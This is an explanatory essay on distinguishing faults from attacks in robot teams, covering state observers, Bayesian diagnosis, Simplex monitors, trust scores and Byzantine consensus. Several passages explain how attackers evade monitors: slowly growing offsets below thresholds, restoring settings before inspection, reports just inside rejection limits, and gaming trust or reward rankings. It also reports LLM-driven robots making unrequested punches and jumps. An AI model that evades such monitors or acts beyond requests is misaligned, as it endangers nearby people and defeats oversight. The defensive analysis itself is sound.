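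### Repairs as tests

The 2018 system confirms a diagnosis by making the repair and checking whether the problem goes away. A supervisor could look for an attack the same way. Each row of the table starts with the rear carrier as the supervisor found it, and the approved software is assumed to be sound. The results are inferred from the assumed causes, not from an experiment.

| What the supervisor does | Worn bearing | Motor setting altered by an intruder | Planted turn that needs a load and an obstacle |
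|---|---|---|---|
| Drives the robot forward with a test load | Pulls left | Pulls left | Drives straight |
| Adds an obstacle | Pulls left | Pulls left | Swings left |
| Fits a new bearing and repeats the first drive | Drives straight | Pulls left | Drives straight |
| Restores the approved software and settings and repeats the first drive | Pulls left | Drives straight | Drives straight |

The workshop can't tell from the first drive whether the cause is the worn bearing or the altered setting, but it can find out by changing one thing at a time. If it fitted a new bearing and reinstalled the software in the same visit, it would fix either problem without learning which one the robot had. If it was an attack, nobody would know to check the other robots. The workshop should also copy the old software and settings before overwriting them, since they may be the only evidence.

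An attacker who still has access can defeat this procedure by restoring the setting when the carrier enters the workshop. The mechanic would fit a new bearing, see the carrier drive straight, and conclude that the old one was worn. Disconnecting the carrier from the network before the first drive makes this harder.

### A physical model inside the controller

The carrier has to leave its job for these tests, whereas a mathematical model of a robot's mechanics can reveal unexplained movement while the robot works. *Janus*, by Longari, Jannone and colleagues, applies this idea to industrial robot arms. Such an arm has a high-level controller, which works out where each joint should be at every moment, and a low-level controller, which adjusts the motors' torque (turning force) to keep the joints there. Janus is designed to detect attacks on the low-level controller.

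It uses a state observer, a program that estimates something it can't measure directly from a model and the available measurements. The model is

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + τ_K

where q stands for the joint angles, and the dots mark their speed and acceleration. The left side is the torque that the movement requires. It depends on the arm's inertia (M), on forces that arise from the speed of the joints (C), and on gravity (g). On the right, τ is the torque from the motors and τ_K is any torque the model can't explain. The observer compares the arm's momentum with the momentum that the known torques should have produced. The result is a signal r, called the residual, which obeys

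ṙ = K(τ_K − r)

The residual therefore moves towards the unexplained torque, and a larger K makes it move faster. If K is 10 per second and a constant unexplained torque suddenly appears, the residual reaches 63% of it after 0.1 seconds and 95% after 0.3 seconds. Janus stops the motors when the size of the residual reaches a threshold.

An intruder who controlled the software could normally switch off such a check. Janus therefore relies on TrustZone, a feature of some Arm processors that divides a chip into a normal area and a protected one. The control program runs in the normal area and the detector in the protected one, which also receives data directly from the position and current sensors. A protected timer interrupts the control program at regular intervals so that the detector can run. Each check took 1.4 milliseconds on a development board. This lets a robot monitor itself in a way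 that is hard to falsify, without a second computer.

The researchers simulated a two-joint arm following four paths, each for ten seconds, under 14 attacks. They also tried three ways of processing the residual, which makes 168 combinations. By a count of the published results, Janus detected the attack in 143 of them, or 85%.

| Attack on the low-level controller | Detected | Time to detection | Largest distance off the path |
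|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or a sudden offset in the position signal | 48 of 48 | 0.01 to 0.08 s | 2 mm |
| Noise in the output or a constant torque | 48 of 48 | 0.01 to 0.83 s | 52 mm |
| Altered control settings | 37 of 48 | 0.06 to 9.38 s | 88 mm |
| A slowly growing offset in the position signal | 10 of 24 | 0.06 to 2.62 s | 281 mm |

Runs without an attack produced no false alarms, but the researchers had chosen the thresholds to ensure this. In normal operation, a real six-joint arm had a residual about a thousand times smaller than the thresholds, which is more reassuring, although the thresholds came from the simulated arm.

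The last row shows Janus's main weakness. An offset that grows slowly adds only a small, constant amount to the residual, so the residual can stay below the threshold while the arm moves further and further from its path. Longari and colleagues argue that slow attacks could spoil the product but pose a limited threat of physical damage. That seems optimistic for an arm that shares its workspace with people, since a deviation of 28 centimetres could be enough to hit someone. Wear also usually causes slow divergence, so Janus is least reliable against the attacks that would best imitate wear.

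An alarm from Janus doesn't identify the cause either. The unexplained torque includes the effects of friction and other disturbances as well as those of any attack. The underlying method was originally a way to detect failed motors, and roboticists also use it to detect collisions. Longari and colleagues can interpret an alarm as a sign of an attack because they assume that the sensors, the motors and the high-level controller are trustworthy. They acknowledge that wear could cause false alarms if the threshold is low, and that a stealthy attack could go undetected if it is high.

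A second check in the protected area could help separate the two. It would calculate the torque that the approved settings should produce from the same targets and sensor readings. If the controller sent a different torque, its software or settings would have changed, as with the carrier's weakened motor setting. If the controller sent the right torque and the wheel still lagged, the trouble would be in the mechanics or the surroundings. Even a mismatch in torque wouldn't prove an attack, because a memory error can also change a setting.

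Evidence from outside the robot is useful too. *ViSTR-GP* argues for checking industrial robots against independent physical evidence, because a compromised controller can corrupt the feedback that ordinary monitoring relies on. The front carrier could supply such evidence by comparing what it sees with what its partner reports. If the rear carrier reports a straight path while swinging left, it may be sending false data, though the 2018 swarm treats this kind of disagreement as the sign of a fault. Robots in that swarm estimate their speed from their motor commands, so one with a weak motor will overstate its speed even without an intruder.

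### Combining physical and network evidence

Physical evidence alone often fits both a fault and an attack. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) attributes the limited accuracy of earlier methods for distributed energy systems, such as grid-connected solar panels and batteries, to their reliance on physical laws or measurements. It notes that industry typically analyses these together with information from the computers. Its method traces how data about physical quantities moves through the software, then uses patterns based on expert knowledge to connect digital and physical information. In a robot team, a similar method might link the weak left wheel to a log entry showing that someone changed its motor setting over a remote connection.

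A Bayesian network can turn such clues into a probability. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and numbers for how strongly each affects the next. Chockalingam and colleagues built one for Dutch floodgates in *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*. It helps determine whether a sensor is sending incorrect water levels because of a technical failure or an attack, since replacing the sensor won't help if an intruder is falsifying the readings.

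The network has three layers. The top layer contains conditions that make one cause more likely, the middle layer contains the cause (attack or technical failure), and the bottom layer contains test results. Five conditions make an attack more likely, including easy physical access, easy network access and out-of-date sensor software. Three make a technical failure more likely: poor maintenance, a lack of shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to hazards such as severe weather or passing ships.

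With eight yes/no conditions, a full table of probabilities would have 256 entries. The researchers reduced the numbers they needed from experts to nine by assuming that each condition acts independently:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀) · Π(1 − v_i)] · Π(1 − d_j)

Here v_i is the probability that condition i, acting alone, makes an attack the cause. The number v₀ covers routes to an attack that the model leaves out, and d_j is the probability that condition j prevents an attack from being the cause. The products include only the conditions that are present.

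Suppose, with invented numbers, that the carriers have an open wireless connection (v = 0.3) and outdated software (v = 0.2), and that v₀ is 0.02. The probability of an attack is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%. If the bearings are also overdue for maintenance (d = 0.7), it falls to about 14%. The mechanic then replaces the bearing, but the carrier still pulls left. If the pull continues after this repair in 90% of attacks and 10% of faults, the probability of an attack rises to 58%. The supervisor should then disconnect the carrier, even though a fault looked much more likely before the repair.

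The example also shows how an attacker could use the model to avoid suspicion. Overdue maintenance cut the estimated probability of an attack by more than two thirds, so a badly maintained robot would be a good target.

In one of the researchers' two floodgate scenarios, the sensor is poorly maintained and reads correctly again after cleaning, which suggests a technical failure. In the other, the sensor is well maintained but easy to reach, and a second sensor also gives incorrect levels, which suggests an attack. A shared problem is weaker evidence of an attack among robots, because a wet floor or a bad update can also affect several carriers at once.

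The floodgate model's network evidence covers only how exposed the system is, such as whether the sensor uses Wi-Fi and whether the control network is connected to the office network. These conditions make an attack easier, but they are equally present when nobody is attacking. A record of an unexplained login shortly before the problem began would be much stronger evidence of an attack.

Nobody has measured the model's accuracy. The researchers had no access to data on real attacks or failures, so 14 participants helped identify the conditions and tests, and ten experts estimated the probabilities. The two scenarios show how an operator would use the model, but it hasn't been tried on a working floodgate. Its probabilities apply only to one type of floodgate at one threat level, so a robot fleet would need its own estimates.

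### Unsafe actions with no broken part or planted code

All these methods assume that something has broken or someone has tampered with the robot. In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe unsafe behaviour that can occur without either. They tested four commercial robots: the Unitree G1 and Go2, the Booster K1 and the AgiBot X2. Such robots use a large language model to interpret what a person wants and smaller programs to turn the model's answer into movements.

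The robots performed unrequested physical actions, although they detected no malicious intent and gave no safety warning. The Go2 jumped forward without the confirmation it was supposed to need, the G1 made a punching motion, and the K1 carried out whole sequences of unrequested actions. In more than 133,000 runs across the four robots, the researchers looked for as many of these actions as possible. On the G1, they verified 94% of the actions it can perform. This figure comes from a deliberate search, so it doesn't measure how often such actions would occur in ordinary use.

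Huang and colleagues trace the behaviour to two kinds of misunderstanding. Sometimes the language model inferred a wish the person had not expressed. At other times it interpreted the person correctly, but the program that turned its answer into a movement misinterpreted that answer.

This is hard to classify. It could count as a fault, since the mismatch between the two programs is an unintended defect. But if someone provokes the punch on purpose, it becomes malicious behaviour, even though the robot, the defect and the movement are the same as in an accident. *Systemization of Knowledge* has a separate category, the control-semantic fault, for cases where the physical and computational interpretations of a system's behaviour diverge. This category nearly fits, but it doesn't tell a supervisor whether anyone meant harm.

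The methods above would probably find nothing wrong. The G1's motors would pass every diagnostic manoeuvre, and a state observer would show that the punch matched the commands sent to the joints. The software could still carry a valid signature. A mechanic would have no part to replace, and isolating the robot would leave the same defect in every other robot with the same software. The supplier has to correct how the programs work together, and the supervisor has to check the other robots whether or not anyone provoked the punch.

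## Acting safely while the cause is unknown

The workshop may need a day to find out why the rear carrier swings left, but the robot's partner is holding the other end of the load now. Before anyone knows the cause, a person or a program has to decide whether the robot may continue. That decision depends on how likely the robot is to do harm and how bad the harm would be.

### When to intervene

Let p be the probability that the robot will do harm if it carries on. Stopping it wastes C_stop if no harm was coming, which has a probability of 1 − p. Letting it carry on costs C_harm with probability p. Stopping is therefore cheaper on average when p · C_harm is greater than (1 − p) · C_stop, which rearranges to

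p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_harm)

If harm costs 50 times as much as a stop, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

A threshold this low makes most stops unnecessary. In the example of a hundred flagged deviations, suppose each of the nine faults and the one attack has a 30% chance of tipping the load, while the adaptations are harmless. The average chance of harm per flag is then 3%, so under the rule the robot should stop all 100 times, although 97 of those stops would prevent nothing. If the team produced these flags in one day and each stop took five minutes, it would lose about eight hours of robot time to false alarms, or twice that if a partner had to wait each time too.

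A milder restriction can avoid much of this loss. Suppose slowing the robot down causes a tenth of the loss that stopping it does and prevents 80% of the harm. The table shows the average loss from each choice, where 1 is the loss from an unnecessary stop.

| Probability of harm | Carry on | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 3% | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 1.09 | 0.90 |

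With these numbers, slowing down is the best choice whenever the probability of harm is between about 0.25% and 8%. Buhnova recommends restrictions that adapt in this way when a robot's reputation falls too low, because the robot may have been wrongly judged untrustworthy.

The threshold also depends on the surroundings. If the worst outcome is a dented crate, counted as five times as bad as a stop, the threshold is 17%. Beside a staff walkway, where harm might be a thousand times as bad as a stop, it is 0.1%.

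Stopping can be dangerous. If two robots are carrying a load and one halts abruptly, the load may tip, so they need a joint procedure, such as slowing down together and lowering the load. If alarms often trigger stops, an attacker who can provoke alarms can halt the fleet without taking control of any robot.

### Safety envelopes and fallback controllers

A safety envelope is a set of limits that a robot must stay within, for example on its speed or its distance from obstacles. The Simplex architecture is an established way to enforce one. It combines a high-performance controller, which may be learned and may change freely, with a simple fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers and update control software safely on running systems. Such methods are called runtime assurance. The trustworthiness checker in RoboSAPIENS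 uses a similar idea.

The fallback only has to keep the robot safe, not do its job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For the carriers, a program that slows both robots and lowers the load would be enough.

The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still prevent the harm. For two robots driving towards each other, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, express this condition as

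distance − (Δv)² / (4a) ≥ d_min

where Δv is the speed at which the robots approach each other, a is the hardest that each can brake, and d_min is the smallest gap allowed. Suppose both drive at 1 metre per second, can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and must stay half a metre apart. They need 1 metre to brake, so the situation is recoverable if they are at least 1.5 metres apart. But if the monitor checks only every tenth of a second, it has to allow for both robots accelerating until the next check. It must then switch at about 1.9 metres.

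In this design, every robot has its own monitor and fallback, and the two robots in any pair share responsibility equally for staying apart. The researchers prove that the team stays safe if every robot runs the system and the team starts in a recoverable state. They also simulated a flock of 15 robots for 50 seconds, once with the system and once without. Without it, robots came too close to each other several times before the flock settled at about 40 seconds. With it, no robots came too close, and the flock settled at about 18 seconds. The fallbacks were in control 2.47% of the time on average. Both runs used accurate sensing, and hand-written rules in place of learned controllers.

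The proof doesn't cover the case where an intruder has hijacked a robot and switched off its monitor. In the example above, the healthy robot would brake to a halt, and the hijacked one could then drive into it.

#### A rover under simulated attack

One way to protect the monitor is to isolate it from the learned controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this on a real four-wheeled rover that drove along a laboratory corridor. A program called a hypervisor divided the rover's computer into two domains. The neural network ran in one, which had internet access. The monitor and the fallback ran in the other, which had no internet access and had sole control of the motors and the lidar.

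The monitor used three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

In one test, the researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. In another, they threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. They then simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, which normally stayed below 1 metre per second. The rover weaved along the corridor and came close to the walls, where the monitor slowed it down. The rover reached the end without a collision or a safety stop.

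The monitor's limits didn't depend on the cause of the doubled speed, so they would have applied equally if a software fault, rather than an attack, had produced it. But these were demonstration runs, so they don't show how often the system would fail. The attack also affected only the speed commands and didn't test whether an attacker could break through the hypervisor.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the fallback controller with checks during operation, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. In a case study with modelled groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks avoided every collision, although they occasionally issued unsafe commands. A related design in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022)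 kept a simulated power grid safe while an attacker manipulated the inputs of its neural controller. It switched to the fallback only shortly before a safety violation would have become unavoidable.

#### Returning control

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it has taken over. For a learning robot, one clumsy turn would then end its useful work. Nesti and colleagues also built a version that balanced a pendulum and returned control automatically. It switched to the fallback when an index of instability reached 1, and switched back only when the index had fallen to 0.1. The wide gap prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

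*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) also retrains the neural network after it triggers the fallback. This makes sense if the network made a mistake, but it would not remove planted code elsewhere in the robot, and it might teach the network to compensate for a worn bearing that nobody has noticed. The robot should therefore log the reason for each switch to the fallback, even if it is soon back at work.

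### Harm that stays within the limits

Finding the cause still matters even if an envelope works whatever the cause, partly because a robot can obey every limit on its movement and still do harm. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, imagines criminals who herd a delivery robot into an alley by repeatedly placing boxes in its path. The robot avoids each box correctly and drives safely to the place where they rob it.

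In another of Colledanchise's scenarios, an arsonist replaces a building's fire extinguishers with printed pictures before setting it on fire. He tried such a picture on a commercial image-recognition service, which labelled it a fire extinguisher with a score of 94%. A surveillance robot fooled by the pictures could complete its patrol within its motion limits and report that everything was in order.

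Harm can also come from the combined effect of many robots. Someone might order a thousand pizzas from automated pizzerias for delivery near a hospital, so that the vehicles block the ambulances even though each vehicle is driving legally.

Colledanchise suggests monitoring the task as well as the movement, for example by raising an alarm if the robot hasn't reached its destination within a set time. This should detect the delivery robot's detour, though perhaps only after the robbery. It wouldn't detect the false fire extinguishers, because the patrol ends on time.

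Tightening the limits is a poor remedy because it also suppresses useful changes. Nesti and colleagues kept the zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only 2 metres wide. If the rover had learned from an update to drive safely at 2 metres per second, the monitor would still have slowed it near the walls, as it did during the attack. Someone has to establish that the new behaviour is a sound adaptation before relaxing the limits.

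An envelope makes it less urgent to find the cause. Suppose it reduces the worst likely harm from being as bad as 50 stops to being as bad as five. The threshold for stopping the robot then rises from a 2% probability of harm to 17%, so the carriers in the earlier example, at 3%, could keep working while the supervisor investigates.

### Trust scores

An envelope has no memory, so it treats a robot that reaches the limits every day like one that has never done so. A trust score keeps a record of past conduct. One common formula is

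trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad acts so far. This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate an unknown success rate from counts. A new robot starts at 0.5, and each act moves the score less than the one before.

This score reacts slowly when a robot has a long good record. After 100 good acts and then 10 bad ones, a robot still scores 0.90. The usual remedy is to give old evidence less weight, for example by multiplying the counts of good and bad acts by 0.9 before adding each new act.

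| The robot's record | Score without fading | Score with fading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good acts | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 100 good, then 7 bad | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 100 good, then 10 bad | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 100 good, 10 bad, then 10 good | 0.91 | 0.73 |

With fading, a long-reliable robot's score falls below 0.5 after seven bad acts. The score also recovers quickly, which is fair to a newly repaired robot, but it can never exceed 0.92. If every bad act did serious harm, a 2% threshold would require a score of at least 0.98, so no robot could ever qualify to work. A fading factor of 0.99 raises the maximum score to 0.99, but a reliable robot's score would then fall below 0.5 only after 69 bad acts. A trust score is therefore more useful for deciding how much freedom a robot should have over the coming days than for deciding whether to brake now.

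The result also depends on what counts as a bad act. If every deviation counts, a carrier with a better way of turning will lose its good reputation after seven turns. Buhnova warns that sensitive checks can misjudge a well-behaved robot whose declared behaviour was slightly inaccurate. It would be better to count outcomes, such as whether the load stayed level, and to give more weight to the more serious ones.

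After a software update, a carrier's score still reflects the old version's behavior. Buhnova suggests that a vehicle should build up trust in an update gradually before letting it control critical functions. The carriers could keep a separate score for each version and use a new version only with light loads at first. This limits the damage from a bad update, but a logic bomb triggered only by a heavy load would pass the trial.

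#### Earning trust in order to abuse it

Forgetting also helps a robot that misbehaves only occasionally, a pattern Buhnova lists as an on-off attack. With a fading factor of 0.9, the trust score of a robot that does two good acts for every bad one never falls below 0.6. If the limit is 0.8, a robot can still misbehave on every twelfth act. But an honest robot that makes two mistakes in a row will fall below that limit, even if its record was perfect until then.

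A robot with a bad score may also leave the team and return under a new name, which is called whitewashing. According to Buhnova, current systems give newcomers a starting score between 0 and 0.5. A score near 0.5 makes whitewashing worthwhile, while a score near 0 may never give an honest newcomer a chance to prove itself. A key stored in each robot's security chip would make it harder to return under a new name. Robots that rate each other can conspire to praise a bad robot or discredit a good one.

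*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues, 2024) considered a more direct form of abuse. In its simulation, 15 robots trained a shared model that predicts how other robots move. A robot paid five tokens to submit its version of the model. In each round, seven submissions were ranked by their distance from the current shared model, and the one at the median distance came first. The five best-ranked robots gained tokens and the other two lost some.

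The researchers then introduced "smart" robots that did no training. To rank highly and collect tokens, these robots guessed the next shared model by adding small random changes to the current one. This can work because the ranking depends only on a model's distance from the current one, not on how well the model predicts. Under this ranking, two of the seven robots also lose tokens even when all seven are honest, and a robot that has learned something unusual will tend to be one of them.

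### Agreeing despite false reports

Robots often have to agree on a value, such as the distance to an obstacle, even though some of them may be sending false reports. Researchers call a robot Byzantine if it may send false information or act arbitrarily, whether because of a fault or an attack. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease.

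In resilient consensus, the robots choose the number F of false reporters they want to tolerate. Each robot collects everyone's values, discards the F highest and the F lowest, and averages the rest. It then repeats the process with the new values. If all robots can communicate directly and their messages carry no signatures, a team of N robots can reach agreement only if

N ≥ 3F + 1

Seven robots can therefore tolerate two false reporters. Suppose five honest robots measure distances of 4.0, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 metres, and two others report 0. The plain average is 2.96 metres. After each robot discards the two highest and two lowest values, the average is 4.07. If a third robot also reports 0 instead of 4.1, one zero remains after trimming and the average falls to 2.70.

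The limit is this strict because a Byzantine robot can tell different teammates different things. In a team of three, an honest robot that receives conflicting accounts from the other two can't work out which one is lying, and the two carriers have even less information.

If robots can communicate only with their neighbours, the shape of the network matters too. One sufficient condition is that no robot has more than F Byzantine neighbours and the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A network is (2F + 1)-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, some robot in one of the groups has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. A team that splits up to search two rooms may lose this property when the last robot leaves the doorway.

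Trimming also removes honest reports that are extreme. If only one robot is close enough to see a person step out from behind a shelf, the others will discard its warning. Resilient consensus therefore suits values that all the robots can measure, and warnings need a separate route.

### The blockchain swarm

In a Sybil attack, one robot poses as many, which defeats a limit based on counting robots. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) therefore makes robots pay tokens for each report. The robots keep a blockchain, a shared record that every robot has a copy of and no single robot can alter. The blockchain includes a smart contract, a program that all the robots run with the same result.

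The experiment used up to 24 small wheeled robots, which drove at random over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the proportion of white tiles, which was 25%. Up to nine of the robots always reported 0%. The researchers explain that a robot could do this because it is stuck on a black tile, a loose screw has moved its sensor, or an attacker controls it. The smart contract handles all three cases the same way.

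A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate. The contract rejects estimates that are too far from the swarm's current average. If it accepts a robot's estimate, the robot gets its tokens back, plus a share of the tokens paid by robots whose estimates were rejected. If 16 robots submit estimates and the contract rejects three, the other 13 each gain about nine tokens. All robots also receive a small allowance at increasingly long intervals, so that everyone can take part at the start. Robots that keep sending bad estimates soon run out of tokens.

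With nine of the 24 robots Byzantine, the token method's median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, both on real robots and in simulation. A plain average did much worse, with a median error above 6.5 points when only a quarter of the robots were Byzantine. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the token method's median error stayed below 3 points.

The 2023 manuscript gives the limit for rejecting an estimate as 20 percentage points, but a follow-up from the same laboratory gives it as 10. The lower figure seems to fit the results better. If nine of 24 robots report 0% and the rest report about 25%, the first average is about 16%, so a limit of 20 points would not reject the zeros.

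Honest robots can also suffer from false alarms here. In one long simulation, two honest robots sent inaccurate estimates early on, when they had seen few tiles. They lost their payments and earned substantially fewer tokens than the other honest robots for the rest of the run. A robot that is first to notice a real change in its surroundings could be penalized in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that a changing environment would need a more sophisticated contract.

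The method is also slow, because the robots add new entries to the blockchain at least 15 seconds apart. Strobel and colleagues suggest leaving urgent decisions to individual robots. The method doesn't solve the problem of the corrupted majority, because the record is no longer trustworthy if more than half the robots are Byzantine.

#### Reports just inside the limit

An attacker who knows the limit can stay within it. Suppose nine of 24 robots always report 9 points below the current average, while the honest ones report exactly 25%. With a limit of 10 points, the contract rejects no reports, and the average settles at about 20%. Strobel and colleagues expected such attacks to do limited damage, which is true in this example if an error of about 5 points is acceptable.

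The problem is worse in an open swarm, where robots can join and leave during the work. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated a swarm of eight robots, half of them Byzantine, then added only honest ones. The Byzantine robots had already pulled the average towards 0, so the contract rejected the honest newcomers as outliers and the swarm never recovered.

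In their alternative, the robots vote on whom to remove. Each robot draws up a list of suspects by its own method, which the others can't see, and the swarm removes a robot that appears on at least half the lists. A newcomer must submit a set number of valid estimates before it can vote. This probation is a graded restriction, because the newcomer can already do useful work. When newcomers had to submit ten estimates instead of one, the swarm generally removed fewer honest robots and detected Byzantine ones at least as well.

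The approach was still less reliable against robots that reported just inside the limit. When these robots were present from the start, about a third of the swarm remained Byzantine, and the swarm removed more honest robots by mistake than when the Byzantine ones simply reported 0%. The arena's layout made such mistakes more likely because the white tiles lay in two corners. An honest robot that spent most of its time in one of those corners would report far too many white tiles, and its teammates could easily mistake it for a Byzantine one.
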